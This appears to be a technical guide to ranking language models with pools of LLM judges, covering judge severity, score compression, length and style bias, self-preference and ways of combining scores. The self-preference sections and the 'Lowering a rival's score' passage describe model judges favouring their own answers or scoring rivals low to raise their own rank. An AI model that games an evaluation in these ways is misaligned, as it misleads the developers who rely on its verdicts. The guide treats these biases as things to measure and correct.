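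It helps to pick judges that make different mistakes, even if some of them are weaker. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges for each task and looked for better pools that differed by at most two members. They always found one that was more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. On MNLI, the top five included three versions of Kimi. Replacing one of them and a Qwen model with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked 18th and 24th, raised accuracy by 0.8 points. On AlphaNLI, the improved pool included the lowest-ranked of the 32 judges, but that judge was still right 84% of the time, far more often than the weak judges in the 60% example. Li, Yu and Li again chose and tested these pools on the same items, so a developer should check any such swap on new ones.

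A pool should include judges from several model families, mainly for fairness. No contestant's family should supply more judges than its rivals' families do, and the composition results of Awuni and colleagues are the best reason for this. Mixing families does much less to make the judges' errors independent. In Kohli's pool, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between judges from different families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent opinions from 2.18 to 1.93.

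Three to five judges is a good number to start with. Kohli's first five judges supplied 90% of the effective number of independent opinions that all nine gave, so adding more is worth the cost mainly when it dilutes favouritism or gives each contestant's model family equal representation. Cheap judges save money only if they can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Finally, it helps to recompute the ranking with each judge left out, and then with each family left out. Awuni and colleagues recommend reporting how the outcomes change with the make-up of the pool. Recomputing the ranking needs no new judgments when every judge has scored every answer. It can reveal that a contestant's place depends on one judge, even if nobody knows that the contestant was partly trained on that judge's answers.

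## How a judge's capability affects its scores

A judge is capable if it does well at the tasks it is judging. Weaker judges can still improve a pool, as the lowest-ranked of the 32 judges did on AlphaNLI, so a developer needs to know how they tend to go wrong. Capability might affect several things that don't always change together: how severely a judge scores, how well it separates good answers from poor ones, how easily length or layout sways it, and how much it favours its own work.

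### Severity

When Zhu and colleagues had five models judge one another on MT-Bench, each model also scored itself. The table has a row for each judge and a column for each author:

| Judge | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Llama | Qwen | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | 9.62 | 8.58 | 7.16 | 8.99 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | 7.91 | 6.90 | 6.09 | 7.55 | 2.58 |
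| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | 8.52 | 7.26 | 5.99 | 7.79 | 2.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | 9.06 | 8.71 | 8.39 | 8.79 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | 7.96 | 7.87 | 8.02 | 7.96 | 0.15 |
| **All five judges** | 8.75 | 8.72 | 8.61 | 7.86 | 7.13 | | |

GPT-5.2 was the most severe judge and Gemini 3 Flash the most lenient, although the pool rated their answers almost equally. Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest author, was in the middle for severity. Across the five models, the correlation between how well a model answered and how leniently it scored was close to zero.

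The same judges ranked differently in severity on MindEval, a test of simulated mental-health support sessions scored from 1 to 5. Gemini was more severe than Llama and Qwen on this test, so the three stronger models were also the three most severe judges. Severity seems to depend on the task as well as on the judge.

In the 12-model pool of Margalit and colleagues, models with better-rated answers were harsher judges, with a correlation of −0.685 between a model's rating and its leniency. Part of this correlation arises because the calculation leaves out self-scores. A model with very good answers never scores them, so the answers it scores are slightly worse than average. In a pool of 12, a model whose answers are one point better than average would look 0.09 points harsher even if every judge were equally severe. A harsh judge also lowers every rival's rating but not its own. Both effects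 are stronger in small pools. Dropping the self-scores from the MT-Bench table moves the correlation there from about zero to −0.3.

Neither sample can show that capability makes a judge score more harshly. Margalit and colleagues call their figure descriptive, and with only 12 models, the usual 95% interval around it runs from about −0.9 to −0.2. The models in both pools also differ in developer and training, either of which could explain how harshly they score. Both studies also used the pool's own scores to measure capability on these tasks. A better test would compare several sizes of model from one family and measure their capability with reference labels.

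### Discrimination and compression

The judges differ much more clearly in how well they separate better authors from worse ones. On MT-Bench, the three stronger judges scored the best author 2.6 to 2.7 points above the worst, while the gap was 0.67 points for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen. Each average score Qwen gave had a margin of error of at least 0.15 points, so its tie for first place by its own scores could easily be chance.

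Low discrimination also makes a judge's severity hard to judge from its average score. Claude's average is only slightly lower than Qwen's, but Claude scored the three best authors over half a point higher than Qwen did, and scored Qwen's own answers two points lower.

How well a judge separates strong models from weak ones also depends on the task. On MindEval, the Qwen judge's averages ran from 3.26 to 4.04, and it ranked itself last. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MindEval's more specific scoring criteria leave less room for judges to favour their own style. Clear criteria may also make weak answers easier to recognise.

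Low discrimination often appears as *score compression*, in which poor answers score too high and good answers too low. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, compared three judges with people on 5,717 answers to questions about images. One person had rated each answer from 1 to 5. The errors that Kumar and colleagues report at each level imply these average scores:

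| Human score | LLaVA-Critic 7B | Phi-4 15B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.13 |

Phi-4 scored a four-point difference as about one point. Its scores across all the answers averaged only 0.08 points too high, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed this.

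Some compression is unavoidable. No judge can score an answer below 1, so any mistake in scoring the worst answers makes their scores too high. Sorting answers by one person's imperfect ratings also exaggerates compression, as it did with the essays marked out of 1,000. But all three judges scored the same answers and were compared with the same ratings, so neither effect explains why Phi-4 gave the worst answers 1.1 points more than Gemini did. Gemini's advantage was mainly at the bottom of the scale, and it underrated the best answers slightly more than LLaVA-Critic did.

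A judge that compresses scores can still put answers in roughly the right order. On questions about charts, LLaVA-Critic's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.51, the highest in any of the 14 kinds of task. But Kumar and colleagues needed a range about 3.1 points wide around its predictions to contain the human rating 90% of the time, on a scale that spans only four points. A developer could use such scores to compare authors, but not to decide whether a single answer is good enough.

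A judge model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it tells good outputs from bad ones. On image captions, scores from LLaVA-Critic, which its developers trained specifically for judging, had a correlation of 0.906 with human ratings. The correlation was only 0.128 for Phi-4, which is twice as large.

Yang and colleagues tested discrimination more directly by giving 20 judges pairs of answers that two outside models had scored at least 2.5 points apart out of 10. Llama 3.2 3B picked the better answer 51% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 77% and Llama 3.3 70B 84%. Accuracy rose with size among these three, but three much larger models, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-R1, scored only 51% to 55%. At least GLM's score is suspicious, because the model wasn't guessing. When it compared answers of equal quality, it chose the same answer in both orders 83% of the time. The judges had to reply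 with a single letter, which may not have suited every model.

### Errors that a judge cannot see

A judge that can't solve a problem may not notice that an answer is wrong, and so score it nearly as high as a right one. It may also fail to follow an unusually good answer and withhold the top mark. Both errors compress the range of scores. When a judge can't tell how good an answer is, a middling score is the guess with the smallest expected error, and guessing this way would also compress the range.

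Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models that answered questions more accurately also tended to give more accurate verdicts as judges. Across 11 models, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for code.

These correlations probably overstate the link, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own. As with the legitimate ratio, a model that writes good answers could look like a good judge just by always picking its own answer. A cleaner test would have each judge compare only other models' answers.

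Checking can be easier than solving. A judge might spot an arithmetic slip in a proof it couldn't have written, or run a program it couldn't have designed. A judge is most likely to miss a mistake when finding it requires the same knowledge as avoiding it, as with the misread passages in Mahbub and Feng. A reference answer in the prompt helps most in these cases, because the judge only has to compare two answers.

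### Length, layout and wording

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested how much 15 judges favour elaborate answers. They built sets of 30 answers out of true and false statements, so they knew how good each answer was. To about half of the answers they added clauses that sounded authoritative but contained no information. Each judge then compared every pair in both orders. Some of the results:

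| Judge | Preference for elaboration | Share of the five best answers in the judge's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.78 | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | +1.32 | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 100% |
| Phi-4 | +0.34 | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% |

Zero means no preference, and the size of the figures is meaningful only for comparing judges. The bias was strong in five of the cheaper judges and small or absent in most of the expensive ones. The bias doesn't follow price exactly, since Phi-4 is cheap and had little of it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured terse answers. There is also little evidence about the best judges. Opus 4.8 judged only one set of answers, and Xu and colleagues report that they detected no bias in it, which doesn't prove there is none.

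The preference was for apparent substance rather than length. When the extra text was obvious filler, judges marked the answer down.

As in the earlier example where all the judges rewarded C's long answers, ordinary comparisons can't show whether a judge likes elaboration or the elaborate answers are better. In the equation that Xu and colleagues use, each answer's apparent quality is:

**apparent quality = true quality + c × elaboration**

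Here *elaboration* is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and *c* is the judge's bias. Adding one point to the true quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting one from *c* changes nothing that the developer can observe. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on real verdicts, where using 26 times as many comparisons gave no more information about *c*. The problem doesn't affect their own table because they assigned the extra clauses without regard to quality.

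One solution is to show judges a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. Both have the same true quality, so any consistent preference must come from the bias. Another solution is to check a correction against a few trusted labels before using it, because a correction can do harm. On a set of news summaries where people also preferred longer ones, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

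Other surface features also sway expensive judges. *Judging the Judges* compared nine ways to reduce bias in five judges. The judges were much more sensitive to style than to position, and mostly preferred answers with markdown formatting to plain prose. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise answers. The Gemini Pro result disagrees with Xu and colleagues, who found little bias towards longer answers in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two studies lengthened the answers differently.

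With a combination of corrections, the mid-priced Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement with the benchmark labels, at about $0.001 per judgment. Claude Sonnet 4, with the same corrections, reached 69.5% at about $0.015. The 1.5-point gap is too small to show that Flash was the better judge, but Flash did catch up with a judge that cost 15 times as much. Claude, the stronger judge, also needed correction, and one set of corrections raised its agreement by 11.5 points, compared with 7.5 for Flash.

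Stronger judges also tend to give steadier scores when the wording of the instructions changes. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* reversed the order in which the prompt described the five possible scores. On one benchmark, this changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores, 29% of Qwen3-32B's and 46% of Qwen3-8B's. Adding a reference answer worth five points, however, changed more of GPT-4o's scores (46%) than Qwen3-8B's (36%). These changes may be justified, because a reference answer contains information that a good judge should use.

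### Self-preference

A stronger judge is not reliably less biased towards its own work. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. Of the 13 judges that picked the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves, four favoured other models and three were close to neutral:

| Judge | Picked the clearly better answer | Self-preference |
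|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash | 87% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | −0.229 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% | −0.001 |

The two DeepSeek models are the same size and discriminate equally well, yet only the newer one clearly favoured itself, so a developer can't assume that a new version of a judge will have the same bias as the old one. These figures also reflect each judge's general tastes, which Yang and colleagues' baseline doesn't remove.

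Llama 3.2 3B gave the same verdict in both orders in only about 1% of pairs, so the test could hardly have detected any self-preference. Its near-zero self-preference figure therefore doesn't mean that it was fair.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models favour their own wrong answers more often. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 73% of the general-knowledge cases where it was wrong and its rival was right, compared with 52% of comparisons overall. Chen, Wei and colleagues suggest that capable models are overconfident. But they recorded a tie whenever a judge chose a different answer after the two answers swapped places, so a weak judge that always picked the first answer would never appear to favour its own mistakes. Stronger judges may therefore appear to favour their own wrong answers more often partly because their choices are more consistent.

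When Roytburg and colleagues used other models' wrong answers as a baseline, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B still favoured their own answers, while Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B did the opposite. This supports a link between capability and self-preference, but the evidence covers only a few models, all of them old.

Self-preference in newer pools varies too much to follow a simple rule. When one pool of judges ranked one another's medical answers, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own answers far more than Claude Opus 5 favoured its own. However, the other judges ranked Opus's answers higher than Sol's, which left Opus little room to raise its own rank. Developers therefore have to measure self-preference for each judge, whatever the general trend.

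### When weak judges still get the ranking right

Suppose that a judge marks each answer right or wrong. It passes 95% of correct answers but also 60% of wrong ones, because it misses many errors. The share of an author's answers that it passes is then:

**share passed = 0.60 + (0.95 − 0.60) × share correct**

Authors who are correct 90%, 70% and 50% of the time will have pass rates of 91.5%, 84.5% and 77.5%. The judge ranks them in the right order but shrinks the gaps between them to about a third of their true size.

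*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves general conditions under which this works. With two possible scores and enough questions, one judge is enough to recover the true order of the authors without reference labels. The judge must pass correct answers more often than wrong ones, and each of its error rates must be the same for every author, but the developer doesn't need to know these rates. If a judge may have different error rates for its own answers, the proof requires at least two judges and four authors.

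Equal error rates are the most important condition. Suppose the third author in the example makes subtler mistakes, and the judge passes 90% of them. That author's pass rate rises to 92.5%, which puts the least accurate author first. Asking more questions won't fix this. Fluent authors may well make mistakes that are harder to spot, and a weak judge is more likely to miss them.

With three or more possible scores, the guarantee disappears even if the judge treats every author alike. Suppose that a judge scores 100 answers by each of two authors from 1 to 3. The table shows how many answers get each score, with the average in brackets, and what the true scores would be under two different assumptions about the judge:

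| | Scores of 1, 2 and 3 that the judge gave | True scores if the judge gives a 3 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2 | True scores if the judge gives a 1 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | 20, 60, 20 (2.0) | 20, 80, 0 (1.8) | 0, 80, 20 (2.2) |
| Author B | 35, 30, 35 (2.0) | 35, 40, 25 (1.9) | 25, 40, 35 (2.1) |

B is better if the judge is too generous with middling answers, and A is better if it is too harsh with them. The judge's scores are the same either way, so they can't show which author is better. Vossler and colleagues show that adding judges doesn't restore the guarantee. This ambiguity doesn't arise with only two possible scores, because there is no middle score.

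The proof for longer scales shows only that some rankings are unrecoverable. If one author gets mostly 1s and another mostly 3s, their order is the same under almost any plausible assumption about the judge. Rankings are most likely to be unrecoverable when the authors are closely matched.

Vossler and colleagues tested this by having two deliberately weak judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, score 19 models. On two multiple-choice tests, where answers were either right or wrong, rankings from the judges' average scores correlated with the true rankings at 0.92 (GPQA) and 0.88 (MMLU-Pro). On competition mathematics, where each answer could get one of three scores, the correlation was 0.77. The lower correlation fits the theory, but the mathematics was also a different and harder task, and its "true" scores came from the same judges after they had seen reference solutions.

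The GPQA and MMLU-Pro rankings were both calculated on the assumption that each judge has the same error rates for every author. Relaxing that assumption hardly changed the GPQA ranking, but the new MMLU-Pro ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.77. A ranking based on right-or-wrong scoring can therefore still be skewed when a judge misses more of one author's mistakes than another's.

The usual margins of error don't reflect this problem, because they account for chance in the choice of questions but not for the judges' errors. On the mathematics test, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true rank for only 37% of the models. When Vossler and colleagues also accounted for uncertainty about the judges, the intervals widened and contained the true rank for 74%.

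When a pool includes weak judges, it makes sense to ask the judges whether an answer is correct or meets a specific requirement, rather than for a mark out of ten. A pass-or-fail question can't separate a good answer from an excellent one, so it suits tasks on which the models being assessed still make plenty of outright mistakes.

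## How to assign judges and combine their scores

After choosing the judges, the developer has to decide which answers each judge will score and how to turn the scores into a ranking. The simplest plan is to have every judge score every answer and average the scores. But this plan includes the scores that contestants give their own answers, gives weak judges the same weight as strong ones, and requires a lot of judgments.

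### Leaving out self-scores

If the contestants judge one another, the developer can discard the scores they give themselves. Margalit and colleagues found some evidence that these self-scores are less informative. They had 12 models answer 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with known answers. Across the models, accuracy correlated at 0.904 with the scores from other models, but at only 0.538 with the self-scores. Favouritism may not explain the whole gap, because each model's score from the others is an average over 11 judges, while its self-score comes from one judge, and some judges are harsher than others.

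Discarding self-scores can cause a new problem, because each author then faces a different set of judges. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, it changed the averages to 8, 7.5 and 5.5, when the true qualities were 8, 7 and 6. If severities average zero and there is no affinity between different models, the error is:

**error in an author's average = its own severity as a judge ÷ (number of judges − 1)**

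For B, whose severity is 1, this is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5 points. In a pool of 12, it would be 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09 points.

The developer can correct the averages by comparing judges on answers that they both scored. Judges B and C gave A's answer 7 and 9, so C is two points more lenient than B. Judges A and C gave B's answer 7 and 8, so C is one point more lenient than A. If the leniencies average zero, they must be 0 for A, −1 for B and +1 for C. Subtracting them from the remaining scores gives:

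| Judge | Answer by A | Answer by B | Answer by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (leniency 0) | – | 7 | 6 |
| B (leniency −1) | 7 + 1 = **8** | – | 5 + 1 = **6** |
| C (leniency +1) | 9 − 1 = **8** | 8 − 1 = **7** | – |

Both remaining scores for each author now equal its true quality. Real scores are noisy, so different pairs of judges would give slightly different estimates. A developer would use least squares to find the qualities and leniencies that best fit all the scores.

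The same problem affects the MT-Bench scores that Zhu and colleagues collected from five models. These averages follow from their table:

| Author | All scores | Without self-scores | Without self-scores, corrected for severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 8.47 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 8.73 | 8.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 8.64 | 8.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.86 | 7.65 | 7.82 |
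| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.13 | 6.91 | 6.79 |

Gemini drops from first to third when the self-scores are removed, mostly because it is the most lenient judge and no longer scores its own answers. The correction puts it first again. The top three are too close to tell which is best, but a developer who only removed the self-scores would have penalised Gemini for being a lenient judge.

Correcting for judges' severity matters less in larger pools. When Margalit and colleagues fitted a severity offset for each of their 12 judges, the top five models stayed in the same order and no model moved more than one place.

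### Lowering a rival's score

A contestant that doesn't score itself can still improve its own rank by scoring a rival lower. Suppose judge B gives A's answer a 5 instead of a 7. Without self-scores or a severity correction, A's average falls from 8 to 7. B's average is still 7.5, so B now ranks first.

Correcting for severity helps here because the fit attributes part of the low score to B's harshness. The corrected qualities are 7.0 for A, 6.7 for B and 6.3 for C, so A stays first. But if the true qualities had been 8, 7.5 and 5.5, the same cut would have put B first even after the correction.

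Blind judging doesn't remove a judge's incentive to score its rivals low. Moulin makes this point about human experts in *Impartial Peer Evaluation*. They may consider how a report on a colleague affects their own standing, even when the report is anonymous. A model can lower its rivals' scores without knowing which rival wrote an answer, since every answer except its own comes from a rival.

Margalit and colleagues describe their judges as prompted evaluators rather than strategic ones, but they recommend safeguards if developers start to train or prompt models to do well in such rankings. Even a non-strategic judge pushes its rivals down when it ranks its own answer too high. Deleting the judge's own answer from its list and renumbering the others removes this effect.

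### Why simple rules can't prevent it

In peer selection, a rule is impartial if participants' votes never affect their own chances of winning. *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) shows that ordinary voting fails this test even when nobody can vote for themselves. Suppose that every model has received one vote and a tie-break makes model X the winner. If X switches its vote to a different rival, that rival has two votes and wins, so X's vote affects whether X wins.

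*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies rules for picking winners when each participant can nominate any number of the others. A good rule should pick participants with many nominations, but the paper proves that any impartial rule that doesn't use chance will sometimes pick only participants with no nominations when someone else has one. Suppose that there is one winner, X and Y nominate each other, nobody else nominates anyone, and the rule picks X. If Y withdraws its nomination, an impartial rule can't let this change whether Y wins, so Y still loses even though it is now the only participant with a nomination. The result holds for any number of winners, as long as at least one participant loses.

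The easiest solution is to use judges that aren't contestants. If the contestants have to judge, the developer can split them into groups at random and pick each group's winners using only scores from the other groups. The scores a model gives then can't affect its own group's result, as long as the number of winners from each group doesn't depend on those scores.

### What splitting the contestants costs

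With two groups and one winner, the developer picks a group at random and selects its best member according to the other group. Alon and colleagues proved that the winner will have, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular participant. The guarantee is a quarter because, on average, half of that participant's nominations come from the other group and therefore count, and its group has a one in two chance of supplying the winner. *Optimal Impartial Selection* describes a different random procedure that raises the guarantee to a half, and proves that no impartial procedure can do better.

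These guarantees cover the worst case, and the loss in selection quality is smaller when there are many winners. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) simulated a funding competition with 130 proposals, 30 winners and four groups. The paper's impartial method picked about one fewer of the best proposals than ordinary scoring did, and two fewer in the worst case. The simulation assumed that applicants scored honestly under both methods, so it measures the loss from using an impartial method when nobody cheats.

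Their method also avoids a weakness of fixed quotas. Suppose 18 contestants in three groups compete for six prizes, and everyone agrees that four of the best six are in the first group and two in the second. A quota of two winners per group would leave out two of the best six and reward two contestants from the third group. Aziz and colleagues instead have each judge divide one point among the contestants it reviews outside its own group, and give each group a share of the prizes that matches its share of the points. Because each judge hands out exactly one point, it can't increase its own group's share by scoring everyone else harshly.

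Holzman and Moulin offer a method that doesn't use chance. The contestants form districts, and anyone nominated by a majority of their own district becomes a local winner. All the other contestants' nominations then decide between the local winners. If no district has a local winner, a contestant chosen in advance wins, possibly without any nominations. Holzman and Moulin proved that no impartial rule can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that a contestant nominated by everyone else wins.

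Splitting is less useful for a typical model leaderboard, which ranks perhaps ten models instead of picking 30 winners from 130. With two groups, no judge scores authors from both, so the developer can't tell whether one group is better or just has more lenient judges. Outside judges avoid this problem because they can score authors from both groups.

### Averages, standard scores and ranks

A raw average gives more influence to judges that use a wider range of scores. On MT-Bench, Claude therefore had much more effect on the final ranking than Qwen, which helped because Qwen could hardly tell the assessed models apart.

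Developers sometimes standardise scores to give every judge equal influence:

**standard score = (score − judge's average) ÷ standard deviation of the judge's scores**

Standardising each judge's five averages greatly increases Qwen's influence. Qwen gave its own answers an average of 8.02, only 0.06 above its overall average of 7.96. But the standard deviation of its five averages is also about 0.06, so its own answers get a standard score of +1.08. Claude scored GPT-5.2's answers 0.70 points above Claude's overall average, yet their standard score is only +0.68. Qwen's 0.06-point difference is well within the margin of error, so standardising gives noise more weight in the combined scores.

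Ranks have a similar effect, because every judge has to put someone first and someone last, however small the differences. The table combines the same scores in three ways, with self-scores included:

| Author | Average score | Average standard score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | +0.86 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | +0.38 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | +0.58 | 2.4 |
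| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.86 | −0.68 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.13 | −1.15 | 4.3 |

Standard scores and ranks both put Claude ahead of GPT-5.2 because they give the Llama and Qwen judges, whose averages hardly vary, as much weight as the others. Ranks also almost erase the gap between Llama and Qwen as authors, because Qwen ties for first place in its own scores, which makes up for placing last with the other four judges.

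It is safer to standardise the individual scores before averaging them. Qwen's margins of error imply that its individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so its own answers would average a standard score of only about +0.09. The choice of method may matter less in a larger pool. When Margalit and colleagues standardised each judge's scores, no model moved by more than two places.

Elo ratings changed the ranking more than standard scores did. The Elo ranking had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the ranking by average score, compared with 0.979 for standard scores. Elo, a system from chess, treats each pair of answers as a match and updates the two ratings after every result. It ignores how large a win was, and its results depend on the order of the matches. If a developer already has all the comparisons, it makes more sense to fit the ratings to all of them together.

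### Weighting judges by their accuracy

A developer who has tested the judges on questions with known answers can give the more accurate ones more weight. For independent judges that mark an answer right or wrong, there is an exact formula. Suppose that right and wrong are equally likely beforehand, and that a judge is right with probability *p* whether or not the answer is correct. Its verdict then multiplies the odds in favour of that verdict by *p* / (1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best weight for each vote is:

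**weight = ln(p / (1 − p))**

In the earlier example, a simple majority of judges who were right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time was right only 79.2% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker judges have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can never outvote the strong one, and the weighted pool is right 90% of the time, the same as the strong judge alone.

If the two weaker judges were each right 80% of the time, they would have weights of 1.39 each, or 2.77 together. They could then outvote the strong judge when they agreed, and the pool would be right 92.8% of the time. At the 75% threshold found earlier, the two weaker judges together would have the same weight as the strong one.

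When a judge's accuracy is close to 100%, a small error in estimating it can change the weight the formula gives by a large amount. A judge that is right 99% of the time gets a weight of 4.60, more than twice as much as one that is right 90% of the time. A judge that answers all 20 test questions correctly would get an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary mistake to its record reduces the weight to 3.04.

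Leaving out the worst judges is a cruder form of weighting. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-PRE*, did this without known answers by giving candidate judges a three-part exam. A good judge should give the same verdict when two answers swap places, prefer a relevant answer to a well-written but irrelevant one, and be more confident about easy comparisons than hard ones. The table shows how often the verdicts on pairs of answers matched people's:

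| Task | Pool without the exam | Pool chosen by the exam | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 74.0% | 74.6% | 73.7% |
| Open-ended questions | 75.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Dialogue | 74.1% | 81.6% | 80.9% |

The exam improved the pool on all three tasks, including by 7.5 points on dialogue, but the chosen pool was never more than a point better than GPT-4 alone. Most of the benefit came from keeping weak judges from making the pool worse.

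### Estimating reliability from the verdicts

Without known answers, a developer can estimate how reliable the judges are from how they agree with one another. Dawid and Skene published a standard method for this in 1979. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the method starts by provisionally treating the majority verdict on each answer as true. It then estimates how often each judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, and uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct. These two steps are repeated until the estimates stop changing.

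Using two separate rates for each judge makes the method more flexible than using a single accuracy figure, because a lenient judge's fail can count for much more than its pass. The judge in the earlier example passed 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. When it passes an answer, the odds that the answer is correct rise by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. When it fails an answer, the odds fall by a factor of 0.40 / 0.05, or 8.

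For pairwise comparisons, developers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each author a strength and predicts how often one author will beat another from the difference between their strengths. The usual version treats all judges alike. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, added a discrimination figure for each judge:

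**probability that a judge prefers X to Y = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (strength of X − strength of Y)))**

The method finds the strengths and discrimination values that best fit all the verdicts. In a test with six weaker judges and two stronger ones, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo had a discrimination of 3.51, Qwen2.5-7B had 1.42, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers had 0.05. If X is one unit stronger than Y, these judges would prefer X 97%, 81% and 51% of the time, respectively. The Llama model's verdicts are nearly random, so they hardly affect the estimated strengths.

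In that test, the new weighted method's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with a reference ranking, compared with 0.83 when all judges counted equally. But the test favoured the weighted method, because the reference came from applying the same method to the full set of comparisons. In a fairer comparison, with a ranking based on human votes from Chatbot Arena, the correlation was 0.996 for the weighted method and 0.970 for equal weights, so equal weights were already close to the human ranking.

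Weights may matter more for the margins of error. In simulations where judges differed in discrimination, the equal-weight model's 95% intervals missed the true strengths more often as the number of comparisons grew, because they narrowed around biased estimates. The weighted model's intervals stayed accurate, although that same model generated the simulated verdicts.

### When judges share a mistake

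All these methods assume that judges' errors are independent after accounting for the quality of the answers and the reliability of each judge. If this assumption is false, the methods can give the most weight to the wrong judges.

Suppose a pool contains three copies of one judge that is right 60% of the time, and a separate judge that is right 90% of the time. The copies always agree, so they form the majority on every question. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate their accuracy at 100%. The better judge agrees with them 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), so the method would estimate its accuracy at 58%. Asking more questions wouldn't correct either estimate.

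Kohli found that real judges, though not exact copies of one another, make strongly correlated errors. Xu, Tan and colleagues say their discrimination figure measures how well a judge follows the ranking their model has learned, not whether that ranking is correct. So if most of the pool prefers long answers, a judge that ignores length will seem unreliable and lose influence.

Weights based on the contestants' own results have the same problem. Ning and colleagues, whose method gives more weight to models that score well, first tested the idea with weights set by hand. On Chatbot Arena questions, the final ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ranking when all judges counted equally, 0.82 when the models that people ranked highest got the most weight, and 0.72 when those models got the least. Better models therefore seemed to be better judges, but equal weights did nearly as well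 as weights that favored them. With weights learned by the method, the correlation rose to 0.89. The models were all from 2023 or earlier, and the learned weights could still reinforce a taste that the leading models share.

A developer can reduce errors in the combined score by testing the judges on some questions with known answers and weighting their scores according to the results. Giving near-identical judges, such as several versions of one model, a single shared vote also helps. Neither step can correct a mistake that every judge makes.

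### Taking turns

Having every judge score every answer takes a lot of compute. Zhu and colleagues propose that the judges take turns instead, which requires no more scores than using one judge for everything. The developer shuffles the questions and assigns the first answer to judge 1, the second to judge 2 and so on, returning to judge 1 after the last judge. With 80 questions, five judges and one answer per question, each judge scores 16 of the assessed model's 80 answers. Without the shuffle, the turns could line up with the order of the questions and give one judge most of the mathematics problems.

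If the budget allows several judgments per question, the author can write a new answer for each one. Zhu and colleagues compare this with two other plans by calculating how much an author's average score would vary if the developer repeated the assessment. There are *n* questions, *B* judgments per question and *K* judges:

**all judges score each answer: (K × answer variance + residual variance) / (n × B)**

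**a random judge scores each answer: (answer variance + judge variance + residual variance) / (n × B)**

**judges take turns: (answer variance + residual variance) / (n × B)**

*Answer variance* is how much the quality of the author's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. *Judge variance* is how much the judges' average scores for that author differ. *Residual variance* is everything else, including a judge being harsher on some questions than on others. The formulas leave out the effect of the choice of questions, which is the same in all three plans.

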